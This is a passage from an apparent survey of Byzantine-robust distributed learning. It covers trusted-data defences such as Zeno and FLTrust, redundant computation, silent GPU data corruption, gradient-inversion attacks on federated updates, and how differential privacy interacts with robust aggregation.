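Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, explain why a dishonest majority is hard to handle without trusted data. If only a quarter of the workers are honest, the attackers can form three more groups of the same size, each as consistent as the honest one. The server can narrow the answer down to four candidates but cannot tell which is correct. Choosing among K candidates takes only on the order of log K trusted data points, so even a small clean sample can help.

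### Testing each update on trusted data

The most direct test is to apply an update and see whether the model improves. In *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), the server waits until all the updates have arrived, draws a few trusted data points, and gives each update v the score

score(v) = L(θ) − L(θ − γv) − ρ‖v‖²

Here L is the average loss on the trusted points, γ is the step size and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms measure how much the update would reduce the loss, and the last one penalises long updates. The server drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

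The model in the earlier example predicts θ times its input. With θ = 3 and a trusted data point with input 2 and correct answer 4, the loss is 2. One honest worker sends the gradient, 4, and three Byzantine workers send −4. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, the honest update lowers the loss to 0.72 and scores 2 − 0.72 − 0.008 = 1.27. The Byzantine updates raise the loss to 3.92 and score −1.93. With b = 3, the server keeps only the honest update, whereas the median of the four updates is −4.

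If b is at least f, the server keeps no more updates than there are honest workers. The kth-best update overall scores at least as high as the kth-best honest one, so any Byzantine update that survives appears at least as useful on the trusted points as some honest update. The method therefore needs only one honest worker, which can be a different one in each round.

Choosing b too high is expensive, however. The error floor in Xie and colleagues' bound is proportional to

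σ² · (b − f + 1)(n − f) / (n − b)²

With 20 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the factor multiplying σ² is 0.125 at b = 12 and 2.5 at b = 16.

Zeno was tested on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers and four trusted images per round. When 12 workers flipped their labels, Zeno did much better than the median and Krum. When 12 workers sent reversed gradients, it was the only rule tested that avoided catastrophic divergence, although training was slower than without faults. The server had to evaluate 21 models on four images each, which takes less computation than one worker's gradient on 100 images. But neither fault was designed to fool Zeno's loss test, and a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary data unchanged would probably pass it.

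### Comparing directions with a trusted update

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) proposed, uses trusted data to compute an update v₀ at the server. It then scores each worker's update by the cosine of its angle with v₀, and replaces negative scores with zero:

tᵢ = max(0, (vᵢ · v₀) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖v₀‖))

The server rescales every update to the length of v₀ and takes the weighted average:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = (1 / (t₁ + … + tₙ)) × the sum of tᵢ · (‖v₀‖/‖vᵢ‖) · vᵢ

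Suppose that v₀ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and that three of five workers are Byzantine:

| Update | Cosine | Score | Rescaled update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 8), honest | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (4, 3), honest | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| (−30, −40), Byzantine | −1 | 0 | ignored |
| (40, −9), Byzantine, sent by two workers | 0.41 | 0.41 | (4.88, −1.10) |

The output is (3.90, 2.15), compared with about (3.5, 3.5) from the honest workers alone. The two attackers with a positive score change the output's direction but cannot reverse it. Every update with a positive score has a positive inner product with v₀, so the output does too, whatever the share of Byzantine workers.

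Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 trusted examples. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. Krum and the trimmed mean had an advantage because they were given the exact number of malicious workers.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, worst attack | Backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 84% | 10% | 100% |
| Krum | 46% | 10% | 7% |
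| Trimmed mean | 76% | 28% | 96% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 75% | 18% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 82% | 80% | 2% |

One of the attacks was designed specifically against FLTrust, which withstood it with roughly 40% to 60% of workers malicious, depending on the dataset. The low backdoor figure may not hold for other attacks, since FLTrust was among the defences that deteriorated most against backdoors and poisoned data in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

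FLTrust still needs the workers' updates. On MNIST with uneven data, a model trained on the 100 trusted images alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Using v₀ only to judge the workers worked better than adding it to the average.

### When the trusted sample is small or unrepresentative

FLTrust relies on a trusted sample instead of on the workers. To measure the effect of a bad sample, Cao and colleagues drew an increasing share of the 100 trusted images from a single class. A representative sample would have 10% from each class. The table shows results under the attack designed against FLTrust.

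| Share from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 82% | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% | 94% | 92% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% | 92% | 87% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 89% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

A moderately skewed sample did little harm, but the defence stopped working when 60% of the CIFAR-10 images came from one class. Accuracy without an attack was still 79%, so an operator who tested only without an attack would not have noticed the failure. A sample can also be unrepresentative in ways that are harder to see. If it contains no patients with a rare condition, the hospital that treats them may get a score of zero.

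It is less clear how many trusted examples FLTrust needs. On MNIST, 100 images were enough, and using up to 500 helped only slightly. But FLTrust's proven error bound grows with √(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m the number of trusted examples. With a million parameters and 100 examples, this factor is 100, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

Zhao and Wan give the same order for Zeno's error and point out that it is hardly better than the error from training on the trusted data alone. Xie and colleagues had concluded that one trusted data point per round was enough. In their proof, they assumed that the server draws new points from the true distribution each round, which a server with 100 stored examples cannot do.

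The server must also keep the trusted data secret from attackers. Suppose the honest updates average 1 and the trusted sample gives an estimate of 0.8. If half the workers are Byzantine and know this estimate, they can mirror the honest updates around it, creating a second group that averages 0.6. Both groups are 0.2 from the trusted estimate, so the server cannot tell which group is honest.

Zhao and Wan's own method relies on the sample as little as possible. It first removes suspicious updates, much as a spectral filter does. It then uses the trusted estimate in the few directions where the remaining updates vary most, and the workers' average in all other directions. Zhao and Wan prove that the method's error has the best possible order.

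How hard it is to get a clean sample depends on the application. Google asked its employees to type on Gboard to create one, but a server that coordinates hospitals may have no patient data. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods that need a clean sample from their analysis for this reason. An insider could also poison the sample, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if that happens.

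### Computing every gradient several times

If the server can decide which data each worker uses, it can give the same task to several workers and compare their answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) built DRACO on this idea. Its simpler version works as follows:

1. Divide the workers into groups of 2f + 1.
2. Have every worker in a group compute gradients on the same mini-batches and send their sum.
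3. In each group, accept the vector that a majority sent. Add the accepted vectors together.

With f = 1, nine workers form three groups of three, and each worker computes three gradients instead of one. If a group returns 3.2, 3.2 and 500, the server accepts 3.2. Even if all f Byzantine workers are in the same group, the f + 1 honest workers there outvote them.

The server cannot be sure of recovering the correct gradient from fewer than 2f + 1 copies. If only 2f workers compute a gradient, f of them may be Byzantine, and the server cannot tell which half is honest. The other workers' messages do not help because they contain no information about that gradient. Chen and colleagues proved that the 2f + 1 limit applies however the workers combine their gradients before sending them.

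The server recovers the exact sum, so the trained model is identical to one trained without an attack, and there is no error floor. The lower bound on κ does not apply because, in addition to the updates, the server has information about which of them should be equal.

The price is computation, which grows with the number of Byzantine workers rather than their share. Tolerating ten of them means computing everything 21 times, whether there are 100 workers or 10,000. Chen and colleagues timed a large image model, ResNet-152, on 45 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. The figures are seconds per round:

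| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

DRACO took only 2.3 times as long as averaging because each worker had four images per round and communication took most of the time. In a run that spends most of its time computing gradients, the same protection would take about 11 times as long as averaging.

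DRACO also requires workers to share data, so it cannot be used with hospitals or phones that must keep their data private. It does not protect against poisoned data either, because honest workers that process the same poisoned data all compute the same wrong gradient.

A vote that looks for identical vectors also requires exactly repeatable arithmetic. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the addition is done first, but 1 if the subtraction is. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum among thousands of threads and may combine their results in a different order each time. Two honest workers can therefore send slightly different vectors, leaving the vote without a majority. The server could accept small differences, but attackers could hide small changes within that tolerance.

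### Hardware that computes wrongly without warning

Faulty hardware can make a worker Byzantine even without an attacker or a software bug. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without an error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such errors, and that Google estimated one such error occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) traces occasional sudden jumps in another model's loss to a single faulty GPU.

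Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one running the same training. A compiler that fixes the order of operations made all healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

The faults varied widely. On the worst machine, about 3% of the numbers output by the model's attention layers were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. Errors also came in bursts. One machine computed correctly for 450 steps of a training run before its model began to drift from the healthy copy.

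The faults had little effect on gradients. In the worst step on the worst machine, the norm of the error was 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient. Ordinary mini-batch noise can easily be larger, so a filter that compares updates would be unlikely to detect the error. During training from scratch, the loss was almost identical on faulty and healthy machines, even though the model parameters drifted apart.

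Most of this drift was harmless. When the team fine-tuned a language model on question-answering tasks, faulty machines changed its answers no more than reshuffling the training data did. But on one task, a faulty machine caused a jump in the loss near the end of training, and accuracy fell from 90.8% to zero. Two other machines caused similar jumps earlier in training, but those models recovered. Each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, so these results exaggerate the effect that machine would have as one of many workers.

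To learn which errors do lasting damage, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, flipped random bits in 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of training steps, on two small language models. Errors in most parts of the model caused a large jump in the loss that faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word, barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest difference at the end, so watching the loss misses some of the worst errors.

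Their defence has three parts:

- It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- It measures how much the numbers grow or shrink as they pass through each layer, and flags a worker that differs too much from the median of the others. The system then repeats the step.
- It multiplies the loss by a power of two to make gradients larger. In a small number, a flipped bit in the exponent often turns a 0 into a 1, which can make the number 65,536 times larger or more. In a larger number, the same bit is more likely to be 1 already, and flipping it makes the number smaller.

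On models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, this method kept training close to an error-free run and increased running time by 1.7% to 6.8%. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) uses a simpler method that looks for suspicious changes to the parameters and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

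Errors injected for testing may not resemble real ones. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a simulation of a GPU's circuits, only a minority of bit-flip errors affected a single bit, so tests that flip one bit at a time are unrealistic. Xia and colleagues flip four bits per number, but assume that an error will not recur when the chip repeats the calculation. Many of the defects that Ma and colleagues studied are permanent and appear only under certain conditions. A chip that makes the same mistake twice would pass a repeat test, so repeating the calculation on another machine is safer.

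Cloud operators check machines for faults before a job starts and after a customer returns them, using stress tests and a short training job with known correct results. These tests cannot catch a machine that fails partway through a months-long run, and some of the 15 machines had initially passed them. Ma and colleagues also tried adding checksums to matrix multiplications, but the checksums did not detect errors reliably.

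One proposal is to add a spare worker that repeats a different worker's computation in each step and compares the gradients. This design was proposed without being tested, but it resembles Google's use of standby machines to scan for errors while training Gemini. With 100 workers, the spare adds about 1% to the computation, compared with 200% for DRACO at f = 1. But it checks each worker only once every 100 steps on average, and the operator may have to restore an earlier copy of the model after finding an error.

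### Training without a trusted server

Without a server, workers send their updates to one another and each computes its own aggregate. Byzantine workers can cause honest workers to receive different sets of updates, so the honest workers' models may drift apart. Exact agreement on one vector needs f + 1 rounds of messages. Approximate agreement is less demanding, requiring only that any two honest workers' vectors end up within a small distance ε of each other.

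Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, show why the standard method does not suit neural networks. Each worker considers every group of n − f updates, takes the region that the group encloses, and picks a point common to all these regions. Such a point may not exist. If three workers' updates form a triangle and f = 1, each group of two encloses one side, and the three sides have no common point. A common point is guaranteed only if

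f < n / max(3, d + 1)

For a model with a million parameters, tolerating a single Byzantine worker would take more than a million workers.

Their alternative uses boxes, and it works for any f below n/3 regardless of the number of parameters. In each round of messages, every worker does the following:

1. For each parameter, drop the most extreme values and note the range of the rest.
2. Compute the geometric median of every group of n − f updates, and find the smallest box that contains them all.
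3. Move to the middle of the overlap between this box and the ranges from step 1, and send that point to the others.

Suppose that three honest workers have the values 0, 1 and 2, and a Byzantine worker sends 12 to only one of them. The two workers that receive only honest values move to 1. The third drops 0 and 12, leaving 1 and 2, and moves to 1.5. The largest gap between honest workers has fallen from 2 to 0.5, and further rounds shrink it.

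The quality guarantee is weak because the approximation factor is 2√d, which is 2,000 for a million parameters. The number of groups also grows too fast for large networks, as it does in minimum diameter averaging. In tests with ten workers and uneven data, the method reached over 78% accuracy when one worker crashed or reversed its gradients. These are mild attacks, and one faulty worker in ten is far below the limit of a third.

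### Volunteers' machines

The operator of a training run that accepts volunteers over the internet cannot assume an honest majority, because one person can register many machines. But unlike in federated learning among hospitals, the operator supplies the training data, and so can use both loss tests and repeated computation.

Xie and colleagues considered volunteer computing when they designed Zeno, with a coordinator that has all the data and gives each worker a different part. When 12 of 20 workers flipped labels, Zeno still made reasonable progress, while the other rules, especially Krum, did much worse. However, the workers were processes in a controlled experiment, not strangers motivated to defeat the test.

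The spare worker that Ma and colleagues suggest could also check volunteers' updates, if it chose them at random and kept the choice secret. If it checks 1% of updates, it has a 63% chance of catching a volunteer who sends 100 bad ones, but only a 1% chance of catching one who sends a single bad update. Since one bad update can ruin a plain average, the server would still have to clip or filter what it receives. Volunteers own different kinds of GPU, which may round differently, so the operator would have to allow small discrepancies or require everyone to use identical hardware and software.

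## Protecting workers' data with noise

The updates a hospital sends can reveal its records, even if the records never leave the hospital. Workers can add random noise to their updates to prevent this, but the noise also makes attackers harder to find.

### Recovering data from an update

In the earlier example of logistic regression, a data point with features (2, 1) and label 1 has the gradient (−0.54, −0.27). Most such models also have a bias, a parameter added to θ·x, whose gradient is p − y = −0.27. Dividing (−0.54, −0.27) by −0.27 gives the exact features, (2, 1), and the negative sign of p − y shows that the label is 1.

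If a worker takes one plain gradient step, sending the change in parameters instead of the gradient does not hide the gradient. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) explains that the server can recover it by dividing the change by the step size. Dividing the change in the shared model the same way gives the average gradient of all the workers.

Larger networks and mini-batches require more work from the attacker. In the original 2019 approach, described in *No More Guessing* (2026), the attacker starts with made-up inputs and labels, computes their gradient, and adjusts them until the gradient matches the one the worker sent. The match is less exact when workers take many local steps before reporting, but *SOMP* (2026) still recovered nearly all the text used to train a small language model. After 20 passes over a worker's data, the reconstruction scored 95.7 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap.

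These attacks assume a curious server. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that a worker can recover other workers' sentences word for word from the average alone:

1. The attacker compares two successive models to get the average gradient, then subtracts its own contribution.
2. It looks for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that occurred in the other workers' text. In many models, only those tokens have a non-zero gradient in the input table.
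3. It assembles the tokens into candidate sentences, using the gradient and the probability that the model assigns to each next token.
4. It computes each candidate's own gradient and keeps the candidate if that gradient is present in the average at a consistent strength.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and repeats the search on what is left.

In one test of the attack, four other workers each trained on 32 sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones. Among settings with more tokens than earlier methods could handle, the best result was 80.2%. The attack works best on one family of model designs, and recovery approaches zero when the average covers too much text. With longer sentences, up to a third of those the attack reported were wrong.

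Clipping did not help at all, and the attacker still recovered 100 sentences. Adding Gaussian noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. This does not prove that noisy updates are safe, because a guarantee must also cover future attacks, which might recover some of the text.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single data point from a worker's messages. Let M be the random procedure that turns a dataset into messages, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one data point. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible messages,

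P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one patient's record can make any message at most 1.105 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10, so a large ε guarantees very little privacy. A positive δ allows a small probability that the limit fails.

The usual way to meet this definition is to clip gradients and add Gaussian noise:

1. Compute the gradient of each of the b data points in the mini-batch.
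2. Shorten every gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Average the results.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each parameter.

Clipping is necessary because it limits how much one data point can matter. Replacing a data point changes the average by at most 2C/b, and for ε below 1 the following noise is sufficient to hide that change:

s = (2C / (bε)) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

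Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records and uses C = 1, b = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. Then s is 0.97. A more careful analysis, which uses the fact that outsiders don't know which 100 records are in the mini-batch, lowers the required s to 0.12.

The gradient's length is at most 1, but the noise vector's length is about s√d, where d is the number of parameters, because each parameter gets its own noise. That is 1 for a model with 69 parameters and 121 for one with a million.

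Adding noise to an update protects a worker's data for one round. Privacy losses accumulate over a whole run, so keeping the total ε fixed requires noise that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The server can in principle apply any filter to the noisy updates, because processing them afterwards cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

### How attackers hide in the noise

With s = 0.12 and a million parameters, honest updates lie about 121 from the true gradient. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, and each sends a vector of length 121 pointing against the gradient. These vectors are about as far from the centre as honest updates, yet they shift a plain average by 12, when the gradient itself has length at most 1. The honest workers' noise also moves the average by about 11, but unlike the attackers' shift, it mostly cancels over many rounds.

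A spectral filter can detect this attack, but the largest shift it lets through also grows with s. Attackers have no reason to add noise, so they can use all of the wider spread among honest workers for a deliberate bias.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, cite a test on a keyboard model in which two malicious phones planted a backdoor that worked 94% of the time. They blame the privacy noise for obscuring the malicious updates. But the system also used secure aggregation, which would have prevented the server from inspecting individual updates even without noise.

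### The 2021 argument

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, concluded that the two protections were impractical to combine for large models. They started from the 2017 definition of robustness, whose known proofs require the honest updates' standard deviation to be small compared with the gradient. For minimum diameter averaging, the condition is

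√8 · f/(n − f) · (honest standard deviation) < ‖g‖

Privacy noise alone contributes s√d to the standard deviation, and s is proportional to 1/b. The mini-batch must therefore grow in proportion to √d, or the tolerable share of Byzantine workers must shrink as d grows. With a million parameters, ε = 0.1 and 10% Byzantine workers, the first formula for s gives a mini-batch of more than 30,000 data points, even when the gradient has its maximum length C. A model with 100 times as many parameters would need a mini-batch ten times as large.

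In a second paper from the same year, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that no rule can meet the condition throughout training once workers add privacy noise, because the noise does not shrink as the gradient does. They therefore relaxed the condition to apply only while the gradient is longer than some limit η, and proved that training reduces the gradient's length to about η.

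The experiments used 15 workers, a network with 79,510 parameters and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. With noise but no attackers, accuracy was close to 80% for most mini-batch sizes. Under the more serious attacks, workers needed mini-batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that mini-batches of about 50 reached without attackers. With six Byzantine workers, ε = 0.05 per round and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with mini-batches of 1,500.

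But training reached reasonable accuracy in some cases where even the relaxed condition failed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for robustness, so violating it does not mean training will fail. It also applies to each round separately, whereas momentum can average out much of the noise over many rounds. Guerraoui and colleagues later added a note to their second paper in which they call the definition restrictive and refer readers to a 2023 analysis.

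### The cost of having both

That analysis is *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, in which Allouah and colleagues derived a limit for every possible algorithm. Each of the n workers has m data points, and its messages must be (ε, δ)-differentially private even against the server. Ignoring logarithms, the excess honest loss is then at least of order

d/(ε²nm²) + f/(nε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

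The first term is the error due to privacy alone, and it remains when f = 0. One data point changes a worker's average by order 1/m, so hiding it takes noise with variance of order 1/(ε²m²) in each parameter. Summing this over d parameters and averaging over n workers gives d/(ε²nm²).

The last term is the error that robustness alone introduces, which comes from differences between honest workers' data. More data per worker does not reduce it if G² stays the same.

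The middle term is the extra error from requiring both robustness and privacy. Suppose there are ten workers and f = 2. Two workers hold only the value −1, seven hold only +1, and the tenth worker's data are private. If the tenth also holds +1, eight workers agree and the server must output +1, because the other two may be attackers. If the tenth holds −1, the honest average may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on which workers are honest, and the best compromise is 0.5. The tenth worker's data therefore change the output by 0.5, compared with 0.2 under plain averaging. A robust server has to depend more heavily on a worker whose data determine whether enough workers agree, so an accurate output would reveal that worker's private data.

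Doubling m cuts each of the first two terms to a quarter. Doubling the number of workers halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged if the share of Byzantine workers stays the same.

The middle term is only f/d times the first, which is negligible for a large model. But an algorithm reaches this limit only if its aggregation rule has an error proportional to the honest updates' variance in a single direction. The guarantees for the two medians and the trimmed mean have an extra factor of d, which makes the middle term f times the first. With ten Byzantine workers, the relative sizes are:

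| Parameters | Joint cost relative to the privacy cost, best rule | With an extra factor of d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 |

This changes the meaning of the 2021 result. Large models do need more data, since m must grow with √d to keep d/(ε²nm²) constant. But they need it because the data is being protected from the server, even if every worker is honest.

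The formal lower bound applies only when privacy is strong. For 100 workers with 1,000 data points each, ε must be below about 0.007. Allouah and colleagues say this restriction comes from an earlier theorem they used, and that a different proof could remove it but would give a slightly weaker bound.

### Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging

To show that an algorithm can reach the limit, Allouah and colleagues designed an aggregation rule called smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging, or SMEA:

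1. List every set of n − f updates.
2. For each set, compute the covariance matrix and its top eigenvalue, which is the variance in the most variable direction.
3. Average the updates in the set with the smallest top eigenvalue.

In the earlier example with two parameters, eight honest workers send vectors at the corners of a square around (0, 0), and two Byzantine workers send (3, 4). The ten workers form 45 possible sets of eight. The honest set has a variance of 1 in every direction, while any set with a Byzantine worker has a larger variance in the direction of (3, 4). SMEA therefore selects the honest set and outputs its average, (0, 0).

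Subtler attackers may get into the chosen set, but they cannot move its average far. The set's top eigenvalue is no larger than that of the honest set, and the two sets share at least n − 2f updates. Both averages must therefore be close to the average of the shared updates. Allouah and colleagues proved that

κ ≤ 4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

where κ is now relative to the variance in one direction. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, this is 0.56, and no rule can be below 0.125. Unlike an ordinary spectral filter, SMEA needs no threshold based on the honest updates' variance. That is useful here, since a server that is not supposed to learn much about the workers' data may not know the variance.

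In the full algorithm, SAFE-DSHB, each worker clips its gradients, adds Gaussian noise, and updates its momentum with the noisy result. The worker sends only the momentum to the server, which applies SMEA. Momentum averages the noisy gradients over time, which reduces the noise that reaches the filter. This does not weaken privacy, because the averaging happens after the noise is added.

Training for longer does not eliminate the error from noise. Over T rounds, momentum and small steps reduce that error by a factor of T, but protecting the data for T rounds requires noise with T times the variance. The two factors cancel, so the privacy terms remain in the bound. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the final error matches the lower bound up to a factor of log(1/δ) in the first term.

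The match concerns only how the error grows, not its size. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, the constants in the proof allow filtering to contribute about 81 times as much noise as averaging alone. The running time is a bigger obstacle, because filtering requires computing the top eigenvalue of a large matrix for each of the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose 90 workers out of 100. According to *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, the experiments were limited to a logistic regression with 69 parameters and seven workers.

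### When everyone trusts the server

Robustness and privacy help each other when workers can give their raw data to a trusted server and only the published result has to be private. A robust estimate changes little when someone corrupts a few data points, and a private one must change little when someone replaces a single point. Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei noticed this connection in 2009.

Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, independently found the same general method for making a robust estimator private:

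1. For each possible output, count the fewest data points that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return it, at least approximately.
2. Choose an output at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × count).

An output's count is the smallest number of data points that must change to make it the median. If the data are the whole numbers from 1 to 9, and only those nine numbers are allowed as outputs, then 5 is already the median and has a count of 0, while 6 has a count of 1, 7 has a count of 2, and 9 has a count of 4. With ε = 1, the method returns 4, 5 or 6 with a total probability of 81%, and 1 or 9 with a total probability of 2%. Replacing one data point changes each count by at most 1, so no output's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ε).

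The method would be useless with an ordinary average, because changing one number can move an average anywhere. Every wrong output would have a count of 1, and the method would choose among them at random. A robust estimator produces a bad output only if many numbers are changed, so the method is unlikely to choose one.

Asi and colleagues proved that, for problems with few dimensions and up to logarithmic factors, the best possible error with ε-differential privacy matches the best possible error when an attacker corrupts 1/ε data points (ten points when ε = 0.1).

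Private estimators can also be robust to far more corruption than that. Changing k data points multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose an estimator with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a bad answer on clean data. If an attacker changes 50 of its 1,000 data points, this probability rises by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148, to about 0.015%. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) uses this argument to prove that private estimators with a very low failure rate can tolerate corruption of a constant share of the data. The argument gives no useful guarantee for an estimator that fails 1% of the time.

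Privacy can also be cheap in this setting. To estimate the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction to within a distance α, Hopkins and colleagues need a number of samples of order

d/α² + d/(αε) + (d log R)/ε

where R is a known limit on the length of the mean. The first term is necessary even without privacy. With α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, the terms are 100d, 10d and about 7d, so privacy adds less than a fifth, apart from constants and logarithms. The same estimator also withstands corrupted samples.

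The general method may take exponential time, but Hopkins and colleagues found polynomial-time versions for estimating normal distributions. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness alone does not guarantee privacy. First, robustness guarantees usually assume that the honest data follow some distribution, while privacy must hold for every dataset. Second, privacy has to hide changes in ordinary data points as well as outliers. For example, a median that moves from 5 to 6 is still robust, but the move reveals that somebody's data changed.

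The trusted-server results are consistent with the 2023 theorem because the noise enters at a different stage. A trusted server filters the data before any noise is added, then adds noise only to the result. One data point out of nm changes the average by order 1/(nm), so the squared error from the noise is of order d/(ε²n²m²). Without a trusted server, each worker has to add noise to its own updates before the server filters them, and this squared error is n times larger.

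Attackers also have less power when a trusted server adds the noise, because they can corrupt data but cannot interfere with the noise. If workers randomise their own updates, a Byzantine worker can skip the noise or send anything it likes instead. The 2023 paper cites a 2022 result by Li and colleagues that, even without a trusted server, privacy and robustness reduce accuracy separately if attackers can corrupt data only before the noise is added.

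### Noise that cancels

When trust is only partial, workers can cooperate to hide their data from the server. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) describes a method in which each pair of workers agrees on a secret random seed before training. In each round, both workers use the seed to generate identical noise, which one adds and the other subtracts.

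Suppose that three workers have the values 1, 2 and 3. The first and second share the noise 7, the first and third share −4, and the second and third share 10. The worker listed first in each pair adds the noise, so they send

1 + 7 − 4 = 4, 2 − 7 + 10 = 5, and 3 + 4 − 10 = −3

The three messages reveal little individually, but their sum is 6, as it would be without noise. Each worker also adds a small amount of independent noise, so that the sum is private too.

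Cancellation is incomplete when some workers are Byzantine, because they may not subtract their half of the noise. They can also tell the server their seeds. The noise cancels only in the sum, so a filter still has to compare very noisy updates. Allouah and colleagues therefore replaced SMEA with a faster spectral filter, CAF. It repeatedly lowers the weights of updates that lie far out in the direction where the updates vary most, until the total weight is below n − 2f. It then returns the weighted average from the step at which the top eigenvalue was smallest. CAF's bound on κ is the same as SMEA's, except that a 6 replaces the 4. CAF runs in polynomial time and needs no threshold.

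The table compares the error from privacy under different levels of trust. Here ε measures the privacy of a worker's entire dataset instead of one data point, so m does not appear. The last column uses 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Order of the error | Relative to a trusted server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted server | d/(ε²n²) | 1 |
| Shared seeds with CAF | (f + 1)d/(ε²n²) | 6 |
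| No trust | d/(ε²n) | 100 |
| Shared seeds with the trimmed mean | fd/(ε²n) | 500 |

Shared seeds help most when there are few Byzantine workers. If the number of Byzantine workers grows in proportion to n, the advantage over having no trust shrinks to a constant factor. With the wrong filter, the seeds bring no theoretical benefit.

In experiments with 100 workers, 5 of them using the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the method reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST. This matched training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the attackers gave their seeds to the server, the same privacy required more noise, and accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 points. Training with no trust at all barely exceeded 30%, even without attackers.

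However, the privacy in these experiments was very weak. On MNIST, ε was about 28, so one worker's data could make a message more than a trillion times as likely. On Fashion-MNIST, ε was almost 40. The results show that the filter works with this much noise, but not that the system can offer meaningful privacy at the same accuracy. The network had 431,080 parameters and trained for only 30 rounds.

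A separate test compared CAF with older rules under a weaker guarantee that protects single data points, with ε = 13.7. When attackers flipped labels, CAF kept accuracy at about 90% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, nearly the same as without an attack. The trimmed mean and the two medians reached just above 50% at best. MultiKrum matched CAF on Fashion-MNIST against this attack, but did much worse on MNIST and when attackers reversed their gradients.

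*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) tries to control the noise with two momentum averages. The first smooths mini-batch noise at each worker before the worker clips its update and adds privacy noise. The second keeps that privacy noise from building up in the server's running record of each worker.

Another intermediate option is a trusted shuffler, a service that mixes the workers' messages so that the server cannot tell who sent which. This anonymity lets workers add less noise. But it also prevents the server from keeping a record of each worker's messages, which is one way to detect a small, steady bias.

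## Protecting workers' data with encryption

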